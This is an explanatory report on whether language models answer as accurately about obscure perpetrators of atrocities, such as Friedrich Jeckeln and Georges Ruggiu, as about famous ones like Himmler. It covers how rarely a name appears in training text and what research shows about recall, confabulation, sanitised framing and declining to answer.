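# Do language models judge obscure wrongdoers as reliably as famous ones?

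## The question and what an answer about a wrongdoer contains

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia, including about the worst people in history. A chatbot asked about Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi SS, will very probably mention the Holocaust and condemn his part in it. But hardly any perpetrators of atrocities are as famous as Himmler. Courts have convicted thousands of people of taking part in genocides and other mass killings, and many of them are named in little more than a judgment and a few newspaper reports. It is much less clear whether a model answers questions about them as well.

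In this report, "wrongdoer" and "perpetrator" mean a person whom a court or settled historical scholarship has found responsible for an atrocity, not someone who is only suspected or rumoured to be responsible.

### Where the answers come from

Developers build a language model in two stages, and the first is pretraining. They gather a huge amount of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens slightly more likely next time. If thousands of documents contain some version of "Himmler led the SS", the model becomes very good at guessing what follows "Himmler led the", and the parameters come to encode the fact as a by-product. The model gets far less practice with a name that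 occurs in only a dozen documents.

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a genocide denier's pamphlet or a history textbook. Developers tune it into an assistant by training it on example conversations that show good answers. They also have people or other models compare two answers to the same question, and train the model to give the kind of answer these raters prefer. Some developers also write down principles (one might be that an answer should never treat genocide denial as a respectable opinion) and have a model grade or rewrite answers accordingly. Safety tuning is the part of this training that teaches a model which content to refuse, qualify or condemn. No developer can write an example for every war criminal, so an answer about someone absent from the tuning data depends on how well the model generalizes from the people who were in it.

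A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can answer from training alone, and stating correct facts this way is called factual recall. Alternatively, the developer can connect the model to a search engine, which fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. Search should help most with rare names, but it can only supply what somebody has published.

Answers from training alone show what a model has retained. *LLMpedia* (2026) presents a large public collection of them, an encyclopedia that language models wrote entirely from "parametric memory", meaning without any search. The project's software asks a model for an article and then for articles on the names in it, so the list of subjects grows out of the models' own output. A later paper from the project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), puts the collection at about 1.3 million articles from three model families: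 GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3.2. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their articles show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often a newer model would make them.

### Himmler, Jeckeln and Ruggiu

Heinrich Himmler led the SS from 1929 until 1945, and Hitler entrusted him with planning and carrying out the "Final Solution", the murder of Europe's Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Heinrich Himmler*, SS camp authorities killed around two million prisoners in the concentration camp system. Himmler killed himself with a cyanide capsule in British custody on 23 May 1945, so no court tried him. The evidence of his guilt comes from the historical record, including an October 1943 speech in which he justified the killing to his generals.

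Few people other than historians of the Holocaust know of Friedrich Jeckeln. He was a Higher SS and Police Leader, one of Himmler's regional commanders. On 27 and 28 August 1941 he oversaw the shooting of 23,600 Jews at Kamianets-Podilskyi in Ukraine, the largest Nazi massacre of Jews up to that time, according to *German Mass Shootings*, a teaching text from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). He then moved to Latvia, where he chose a field in the forest near Rumbula station as a killing site, according to *Rumbula Memorial*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that German units and their Latvian auxiliaries shot at least 25,000 Jews from the Riga ghetto in that forest in November and December 1941. A Soviet military tribunal convicted Jeckeln, and he was hanged in Riga on 3 February 1946.

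Little is written about Jeckeln outside specialist works. *Friedrich Jeckeln*, an entry by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, is two sentences long and covers only his command in Ukraine up to October 1941. A model that searched for him and retrieved only this entry would get no information about Riga.

Georges Ruggiu is more obscure still, though fame is hard to quantify. He was a Belgian social worker who moved to Rwanda in November 1993 and, from January to July 1994, broadcast for Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that urged on the killers during the genocide against the Tutsi. He pleaded guilty to direct and public incitement to commit genocide and to persecution as a crime against humanity. On 1 June 2000, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the United Nations Security Council set up, sentenced him to two concurrent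 twelve-year terms. In *The Prosecutor v. Georges Ruggiu (Judgement and Sentence)* (2000), the ICTR judges also found that he "did not strike a blow or fire a shot".

### Facts, framing and caveats

The following answer about Ruggiu is an invention. No model produced it, but its facts agree with the judgment.

> *Invented answer:* Georges Ruggiu is a Belgian who broadcast for the Rwandan radio station RTLM from January to July 1994. During the genocide he used his programmes to incite listeners to kill Tutsi, and in 2000 an international tribunal sentenced him to twelve years in prison. It was a terrible crime, and people died because of it. He also said on air that Belgian missiles had shot down the Rwandan president's plane, but that claim comes from a propaganda station and isn't reliable enough to take as fact.

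The facts, such as the employer, the months involved, the court and the sentence, are the easiest part of an answer to pick out. Each is right or wrong independently of the others, and a reader could check it against the court's judgment.

Moral framing is how an answer presents the wrongdoing. It covers whether the answer names the crime, says who did it, gives it due weight and evaluates it. Most of the framing here comes from a few words in the second sentence, "he used his programmes to incite listeners to kill Tutsi". These words also state a fact. Framing and fact unavoidably overlap, because framing depends heavily on which facts an answer includes and how prominently. The sentence about a terrible crime is a moralising statement, meaning an explicit evaluation added to the facts. Whether models should volunteer such statements is disputed.

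A caveat is a warning or qualification. In the invented answer, the caveat is the closing remark about the propaganda station, which stops a reader from mistaking one of Ruggiu's broadcasts for history.

Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. If the answer gave 1995 instead of 1994, it would still condemn the right man for the right crime, but the date would be wrong because the station was off the air by then. Llama 3.3-70B made larger errors of this kind in LLMpedia's *Friedrich Jeckeln*. The article names the massacres at Babi Yar and Kamianets-Podilskyi and clearly condemns Jeckeln, concluding that his "legacy is one of brutality and genocide". But it says he joined the navy in the First World War and fought at Dogger Bank and Jutland, when he was an artilleryman who later trained as a pilot. It also says that Albert Speer and Baldur von Schirach testified against him at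 his trial, when both men were themselves on trial at Nuremberg. Fluent inventions like these, which take the place of missing knowledge, are called confabulation. GPT-5-mini's version of the article is better. It gets the Rumbula massacre and the death sentence right but Jeckeln's birthplace wrong.

The opposite failure is sanitisation, in which an answer omits or softens the grave facts and gets the rest right. For example, an answer might say that Ruggiu was a Belgian social worker who became interested in Rwanda through student neighbours, settled there in 1993 and worked as a journalist in Kigali until July 1994. The judgment supports all of this, but a reader would take him for a rather adventurous idealist. Quotation can have the same effect. Ruggiu admitted telling listeners several times to "go to work", a phrase that his station manager had instructed him to use and that came to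 mean killing Tutsi and Hutu opponents of the government. An answer that quoted the phrase without explaining it would be accurate but would hide the crime.

LLMpedia's articles on the radio station contain milder cases. Its *RTLM* mentions that the station relayed lists of names, but the central passage has the broadcasts "coincided with massacres", which suggests only that the two happened at the same time. In another LLMpedia article, *Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines*, GPT-5-mini gave the station a "central role in coordinating, inciting, and amplifying violence". Both texts come from memory and concern the same subject, so one soft answer is weak evidence of how a model treats a topic in general. DeepSeek V3.2's version of that second article is blunt about the station's guilt, but its account of Ruggiu's case is only "Georges Ruggiu pleaded guilty", without the charge.

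Deleting the last sentence of the invented answer would remove the caveat and make the answer fail. Only the reader's own suspicion of the source would then mark the claim about Belgian missiles as propaganda. An answer can also include a caveat where none belongs. Writing that Ruggiu's role "remains disputed" would be false balance, the presentation of an established fact and its denial as equally credible. He confessed, and the judges noted that prosecution and defence had no material disagreement about the facts.

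### Passing over guilt and inventing it

A reliable judge of wrongdoers must neither leave out a person's guilt, as the career summary does, nor invent it.

A model could easily attribute crimes to Ruggiu that he did not commit, even though he was guilty of others. He congratulated the killers at the roadblocks and encouraged people to set up more of them. Because a model works by prediction, and much of the writing about people convicted over Rwanda describes them at roadblocks with weapons, it could easily describe him that way too. That would be false, and the difference mattered to the court. The judges contrasted him with Omar Serushago, who had killed Tutsi himself, ordered the killing of others and received fifteen years, and with Jean Kambanda, the prime minister of the interim government, who received life.

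An error is worse when it blames someone who had no part in the events. The infobox in LLMpedia's article on the radio station RTLM names a living politician from another country as the founder, followed by a question mark. The tribunal's account, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces in its legal casebook, says a committee founded the station. Its members included Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, then an official in Rwanda's foreign ministry. The question mark is a weak caveat to the suggestion that a man founded a genocidal radio station.

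A model can easily avoid one of these errors if it ignores the other, but its judgments would then be useless. If it condemned everyone whose name appeared alongside Rwanda in 1994, it would never miss a perpetrator, but it would also condemn survivors, witnesses and peacekeepers. A model that condemned only people repeatedly condemned in its training text would slander almost no one and would treat Ruggiu as just a journalist. Abstaining, or saying that it does not know, avoids false statements and is right when the model has no information to judge from, but the person asking still learns nothing about the crime.

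Most readers know enough about Himmler to catch the most serious errors themselves. GPT-5-mini, writing from memory in LLMpedia's *Himmler*, gave him a Protestant family background and a childhood in Landsberg am Lech. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, his family was Catholic and moved from Munich to Landshut. Few readers would notice either error, but neither matters much. Almost anyone who had been to school would find an article on Himmler absurd if it left out the murder of the Jews. Few readers know that much about Ruggiu, so the wrong year, the imaginary killing and the missing conviction would all seem as plausible as the truth. The court's judgment is public, but most people ask a chatbot to avoid reading such documents.

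*LLMPEDIA* reports an audit of individual claims from the model-written articles against Wikipedia and a selected set of web sources. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted about 1%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. The sample covered every kind of subject, so these are not figures for perpetrators specifically. Refuting a claim requires a source that covers the point, and such a source may be hard to find for a minor figure in a distant atrocity. A low count of proven errors is therefore weak evidence that models are accurate about people like Ruggiu.

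## How to measure how well known a wrongdoer is

Ruggiu is clearly more obscure than Jeckeln, but it is hard to say by how much, partly because "obscure" can mean two things. The public may not know a person, or the text a model learned from may hardly mention them. These usually go together, but the second matters more for a model answering without search. Entity frequency is how often a model's training text mentions an entity, which is a particular person, place or event that a text can name.

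### Counting mentions in open training text

For a few models, anyone can count how often a wrongdoer's name appears in the training text. The research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo models together with the text it trained them on, an 11-terabyte collection called Dolma. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often Dolma mentions the entities in a large subset of Wikidata, the free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. They searched for each entity's name and all its listed aliases, then added up the hits. An ordinary search program reads the whole collection for every search, so they built an FM-index, a compressed index in which search time depends on the length of the name and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes instead of 20 hours.

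About two-thirds of the entities with English names had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and only about 5% had more than 100,000. Researchers call the rarely mentioned majority the long tail. Himmler is very probably in the top 5% and Ruggiu in the bottom two-thirds, while Jeckeln could have more or fewer than 1,000 mentions.

A name search counts other things with the same name and misses passages that refer to the person in some other way. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems by labelling the mentions in English Wikipedia with Wikidata's unique identifiers. They used Wikipedia's hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entities, and another that matches expressions such as "their" or "the team" to the people or things they refer to. In one of their examples, "Buffalo" is a football team in one sentence and a city in another. Over 97% of the passages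 they retrieved by identifier concerned the right entity. With name searches, that share fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages.

Jeckeln and Ruggiu have unusual surnames, so a name search would produce few false hits for them, but it would probably miss many passages that refer to them without using their names. In a court judgment, the defendant is typically named at the start and then called "the accused" for many pages, and the judgment is one of the main sources on Ruggiu.

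Labelling also takes a lot of computing. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end processors to label a corpus about 0.09% of the size of OLMo 2's training text. Labelling all of that text would take roughly a thousand times as much computing.

None of these methods works for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers do not publish the training text. Counts from Dolma may still give a rough idea of how often a name appears in that text. A study by He and colleagues used Dolma counts to predict which facts OLMo would fail to recognise, and found much the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training text is also undisclosed. A name that is rare in one huge collection of web pages is probably rare in another, unless a developer has added something like an archive of tribunal records.

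### Wikipedia and Wikidata as substitutes

Most researchers use a substitute for the training text, and the most convenient is Wikipedia page views. GlyphSignal, a website that republishes these figures, lists 215,601 views of the Himmler article in the 30 days to 25 February 2026, about 33 times the 6,608 it lists for Jeckeln in the 30 days to 26 February. The site features articles when interest in them jumps, so Jeckeln's usual figure may be lower. For Ruggiu, a researcher would have to get the count from Wikipedia's own traffic data.

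Page views measure how often people read an article, but a model learns from what people have written, so a long article that nobody opens is still training text. Page views also don't show why readers were interested. GlyphSignal automatically filed Jeckeln under "Entertainment" and suggested that articles of this type trend because of award ceremonies and film releases.

A ranking by page views is also a poor source of perpetrators. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) started from the 1,000 most-viewed articles about people on English Wikipedia during one year. Of the 995 people they kept, 382 came from film and television, 229 from sport and only 123 from politics.

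The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about someone is steadier, since articles stay up after news coverage fades. Pantheon, a database of famous people, uses this number as an entry requirement. Its first version covered the 11,341 people with biographies in more than 25 languages, according to The Living Library's *Pantheon*. The measure is crude for people with few articles, because a three-sentence translation counts as much as a full biography. Ruggiu's score could double if one person translated a few short articles about him.

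A third substitute is the number of links in Wikidata, which stores facts as statements connecting two items, such as a person and a place of birth. The more statements an entity appears in, the better known it presumably is. He and colleagues tested this by comparing Wikidata counts with mentions in Dolma, taking logarithms of both so that a few enormous values would not dominate. The correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one count accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.26.

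The comparison covered every kind of entity, so the agreement for people alone might be better. Errors in the name search would also have lowered the correlation. Wikidata could still mislead about perpetrators, though. Jeckeln had many ranks, commands and medals, and editors can enter each one as a separate statement. Ruggiu was a social worker who spent a few months at a radio station, so the gap between their Wikidata counts would be partly due to the number of decorations the SS gave out.

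### The adjusted popularity index

Some researchers combine several measures into one score. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, needed a list of politically relevant people for a study of how models describe them. They started from a later version of Pantheon with 88,937 people and ranked candidates by an Adjusted Historical Popularity Index:

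AHPI = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

Here L is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the person, and v is the number of page views outside the English edition. CV is the coefficient of variation of the page views over time, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. CV is high when readers come in bursts. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so doubling L or v adds 0.69 to the score whether the person is famous or obscure.

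The inputs below are invented. They might suit a notorious leader and a little-known regional commander.

| | Notorious leader | Regional commander |
|---|---|---|
| Language editions (L) | 100 | 10 |
| Non-English page views (v) | 5,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ln(L) | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| ln(v) | 15.42 | 9.90 |
| −ln(CV) | +0.69 | −0.41 |
| AHPI | 20.72 | 11.80 |

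The difference of 8.92 corresponds to a factor of 7,500, which comes from ten times as many editions, 250 times as many views and a third of the variation.

The CV term lowers the scores of people who are famous only briefly. Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026) describes how some bursts of attention fade quickly while others leave a permanently higher level of interest. Suppose two people each have 120,000 views in a year. The monthly CV is about 3.3 for the first, whose views all fall in a single month, and might be 0.3 for the second, whose views are fairly even. The first person's score is 2.4 lower as a result, as if they had an eleventh of the views. This seems sensible for a minor perpetrator whom people look up only during a trial. Ruggiu was sentenced in June 2000, before Wikipedia existed, so his figures don't include the interest his sentence aroused at the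 time.

The index worked reasonably well for finding globally prominent people, but it is much less suitable for finding obscure ones. Someone without a Wikipedia article has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Buyl and colleagues also required a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations, and they set minimum scores by occupation. Politicians and military personnel needed 13, so the invented commander would be excluded unless he had about 66,000 views instead of 20,000. Journalists and "extremists" needed 15, because the researchers expected those occupations to be less divisive. Ruggiu would probably have needed 15 too, which requires about seven times as many page views as a general needed. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that their final list of 3,991 people underrepresents Africa, and few of those convicted over Rwanda could have qualified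 for it.

### What a single number hides

Even a perfect count of how often someone's name appears would leave out much of what a model needs to judge them. Jeckeln was one of the men responsible for the massacre at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kyiv where German forces shot 33,771 Jews on 29 and 30 September 1941. A poem by Yevgeny Yevtushenko and a symphony by Dmitri Shostakovich helped make the place famous around the world, but did little to make Jeckeln known. A model could therefore describe the massacre well and still fail to connect it with him. Similarly, much of the text about the Rwandan genocide never mentions Ruggiu.

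It would be more useful to count the passages that mention the perpetrator and the crime together. When Gottesman and colleagues tested their models on general knowledge, they grouped questions by how many passages contained both the subject and the answer. For Jeckeln, a researcher could count the passages that contain both his name and Babi Yar, and do the same for Rumbula.

Counting joint mentions of a person and their crimes would also help with people who are famous for something else. Albert Speer was Hitler's favourite architect and later his armaments minister. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, mainly for his part in the use of forced labour. A book about his plans for Berlin adds to the count of his name even if it never mentions the labourers. He is a major figure by any measure of fame, but those measures don't show how much of the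 writing about him concerns his crimes.

Fame also depends on language. Quantware's *dewiki top 30 2DRank personalities*, which ranks people by links between articles in German Wikipedia, classes 18 of the top 30 as German. Models show a similar effect. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same question, different history* that Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with inventing radio, appeared in 85% of answers to questions in Russian about who invented it and 48% of answers in other languages. Ruggiu broadcast in French, so he may be somewhat less obscure in French than in English. The AHPI would count French readers and ignore English ones, which is a problem if the test questions are in English.

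Shared surnames are a particular problem when some of the people who have them are innocent. The Rwanda tribunal convicted Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff, of genocide, and acquitted Casimir Bizimungu, the health minister. Pasteur Bizimungu became president of Rwanda after the genocide. A search for the surname alone would count mentions of all three men, so a high total would be a poor measure of how well a model knew any one of them.

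Wang and Song controlled for the effect of names by pairing each celebrity with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name. They discarded any control name that belonged to a person whose Wikidata entry linked to ten or more pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. That cutoff works for film stars, but in a study of obscure perpetrators it could allow the name of a real war criminal with nine such links to be used as an invented one.

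### Commemoration

Statues, anniversaries and school lessons all generate text, so official commemoration might help predict whom a model mentions. Guey and colleagues examined this for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They questioned eleven models in twelve languages in June 2026 and had other models code 75,896 answers. For each claimant, they counted up to eight signs of official commemoration, such as a national holiday, a banknote or a statue. They also ranked the claimants by "power", meaning how far a claimant's language and the literature about them dominated the dispute.

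Some questions asked "Who invented X, A or B?" Whether an answer mentioned a given name correlated only weakly with that person's commemoration (rank correlation 0.25) and more strongly with their power (0.47). Nearly every answer named Isaac Newton, for example, though he had no recorded commemoration for calculus. But among claimants with little power, the correlation with commemoration was 0.80. Antonio Meucci, Italy's candidate for inventor of the telephone, is a well-commemorated claimant in this group. The 0.80 figure covers only some of the 49 claimants, so it could easily change with a different selection of disputes.

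Commemoration did not fully explain the effect of language either. Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to the invention of printing, had none of the listed signs of commemoration, yet models named him 11 percentage points more often in Korean than in other languages. Differences in Wikipedia article length explained little of the effect. Guey and colleagues suspect the cause is the wider body of writing in a national language, but they could not measure it.

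Countries compete to claim inventors but have good reason to disown mass murderers. Memorials to atrocities usually honour the victims and mark the place, so they probably lead people to write more about the massacre but may do little to make the commander better known. When people do celebrate a perpetrator, the resulting text is likely to be favourable. For example, admirers of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general whom a United Nations tribunal convicted of genocide, painted a mural of him in Belgrade. Commemoration of that kind could make a perpetrator's name appear more often in text while also making a model's judgment of him worse.

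The inventions study resembles asking a model who was responsible for the Rumbula massacre, where the model has to supply Jeckeln's name. It is a poorer guide to how a model answers when asked who Jeckeln was, because that question already contains his name. It is also unclear in which language a model should be most likely to name him, because Germans have written about him as a perpetrator, Latvians and Ukrainians as the man who organised massacres in their countries, and Russian speakers as a defendant before a Soviet court. The memorials at Babi Yar and Rumbula are good evidence that people write about the massacres, but weak evidence that they write about Jeckeln.

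## How factual recall weakens as a name gets rarer

Language models recall fewer facts about people whose names appear rarely in the training text. Studies from 2022 to 2026 agree on this, but the explanation has changed. Early models seemed not to have learned most rare facts. The best recent models have learned nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested them on, but they often fail to produce the rare ones when asked.

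### Why a model learns rare facts badly

During pretraining, updates from one text can partly undo what a model has learned from another. Thousands of documents reinforce what it learns about Himmler, while a fact about Ruggiu may appear only a handful of times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call this gradient dilution in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They also describe how training can favour a generic guess over a rare fact. The Rwanda tribunal gave many defendants life imprisonment, so a model that predicted a life sentence for every defendant would often be right without learning that Ruggiu was sentenced to twelve years.

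Rare facts also tend to appear in few wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could reproduce the text but not answer questions about the person. Training on several rewordings of each biography largely solved the problem. Much of what people have written about Ruggiu's sentence probably comes from the judgment and the news reports of that week, which repeat each other.

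A model could also easily mix up two minor officials with the same surname, such as the Bizimungus. One reason is that a rare name like "Jeckeln" usually breaks into fragments that also occur in other words, while a common name is often a single token. Badhe and colleagues add that a model represents far more things than its internal dimensions can keep apart, so representations overlap, and frequent ones interfere most with rare ones.

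When a model is unsure which of two names is right, it may also lean towards the more common one. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and repeatedly tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country they had seen more often, in this case France. Later they favoured either the first or the last name in the question. They learned to pick the larger country only if the training text included enough worked examples. When the researchers resampled the text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker, which is good evidence that frequency causes it.

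Some of this preference remained late in training, when the models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common name. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase in every task. They tested areas, birth years and similar quantities, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on responsibility for crimes. If the effect carries over, a model that cannot reliably recall which of two SS officers organised a massacre would tend to name the better-known one.

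### Counting documents and deleting them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues first measured on a large scale how recall depends on the training text. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

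The document counts were noisy. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If ten documents were counted for a question, the model may therefore have seen the answer in only three or four of them.

When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. This suggests that text about Jeckeln's career in general does little to teach a model about Rumbula unless it also mentions Rumbula.

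Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at how people did on the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The people did best on the rare ones. For a more direct test, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on what was left.

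The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the first model had learned the answers from those documents. The two models hardly differed on questions with few documents, because the first had done badly on them too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about well-covered facts, but it doesn't show how much a model would gain from ten more documents about Ruggiu.

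BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts, those with fewer than 100 documents, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15, which is still thousands of times BLOOM's size.

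At about the same time, Mallen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, which are a weaker measure than document counts for the reasons given earlier. The question set, PopQA, became a standard test of knowledge about obscure subjects.

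### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

The forecast now looks wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It separated whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it, which earlier tests had not distinguished.

To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point just before the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the item that came later in the text and two for the item that came earlier. A fact counted as known only if the model answered all four correctly in most of its attempts. They then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results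 for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts it recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones but was much worse at recalling the rare ones. In models designed to "think", or write out intermediate text before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts it had not stored. Because none of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

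Kandpal and colleagues assumed that future models would be larger versions of BLOOM. No developer has announced a model with close to 10^18 parameters, so better data and training must account for much of the progress since then. But small models still store fewer facts than large ones. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. A free chatbot that runs on a small model may therefore have no information about Jeckeln, while a larger model has the information but may fail to recall it.

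The 94.5% figure probably doesn't apply to most perpetrators. The test could have included someone without a Wikipedia article only if another article mentioned them. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and even its least-read pages are likely to be better represented in training data than a judgment in a court archive.

If recall depends on the words that surround a question, a person who already knows a lot about Jeckeln should get a better answer than one who knows only his name. A historian might mention Riga, the winter of 1941 and his post as Higher SS and Police Leader, so the question would resemble the text the model learned from. A student who found the name in a footnote would ask only who he was. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones, so the additional information would probably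 help the historian more than the phrasing.

### Asking about the massacre or about the commander

A model may recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. He et al., whose counts of names in Dolma appear earlier, tested this with relations that hold both ways, such as marriage. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, so a model should accept both statements equally often.

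OLMo 2 confirmed marriages less often when the question named the more obscure spouse first. The researchers tested married couples in which one name occurred at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other fewer than 1,000 times. When asked whether the famous person was married to the obscure one, the largest OLMo 2 model answered yes for 70.9% of the couples. When the obscure person came first, it answered yes for only 45.0%. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common, and it was less than one percentage point when both names were frequent. Siblings followed the same pattern with a smaller gap. For places that border each other, there was almost no gap even for the rarest names.

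He et al. suggest that this gap comes from the order in which names appear in ordinary writing. Sentences tend to begin with the better-known name, and models learn by predicting what comes next, so they get more training in predicting the obscure name from the famous one than the reverse. Their test doesn't fully establish this because it used only true statements. A model that was more likely to agree with any statement that put the famous name first would have produced the same gap.

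Babi Yar is much better known than Jeckeln, so the finding suggests that a model might correctly name Jeckeln when asked who organised the massacre at Babi Yar, yet leave the massacre out when asked who Jeckeln was. This extrapolates from marriages to mass murder, and it may be wrong because a short biography of Jeckeln starts with his name and goes on to his crimes, which helps train the model to recall the crimes from the name. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the text about him is biography and how much is about the massacres.

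Calderon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the model used thinking, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder than the others, so the models had more trouble producing the connection in reverse but not recognising it.

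If a model left Babi Yar out of an answer about Jeckeln but correctly said he took part in the massacre when asked directly, the omission could be a failure of recall, even though it would look like sanitisation. Training the model to condemn atrocities more firmly would not necessarily fix the omission.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

A model that doesn't recall a fact can say so or make something up, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, used a program to write 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and the humanities. The models couldn't use search and were told to answer only if they were confident.

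The test reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures it is possible to work out how each model's answers divide up:

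| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026), harder question set | 79% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus had almost the same accuracy in 2025, but GPT-5 gave far more wrong answers. The best model got 39% of the original questions right when the test came out, and Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 79%. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the latest improvement is larger than the table suggests.

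Even so, when Fable 5.2 fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of only 4%, so when they don't answer correctly, they nearly always decline or give a partial answer. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, though, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

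How readily a model should guess depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile on average when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

AA-Omniscience penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one (k = 1), so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That may be reasonable for a question about the year of a court case, but k should be much higher when a wrong answer would accuse an innocent person of genocide. At k = 19, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

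Developers can shift this balance without changing what a model has learned. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was lower, but by less than the margin of error. A user who asked both models about obscure people might well find the newer one more informative but less trustworthy.

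Other test results are consistent with this pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an earlier Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions from Google. The digest also covers ECLeKTic, which is closer to the case of a little-known perpetrator because it uses facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Across twelve languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of those questions incorrectly, the lowest error rate of any model in the comparison.

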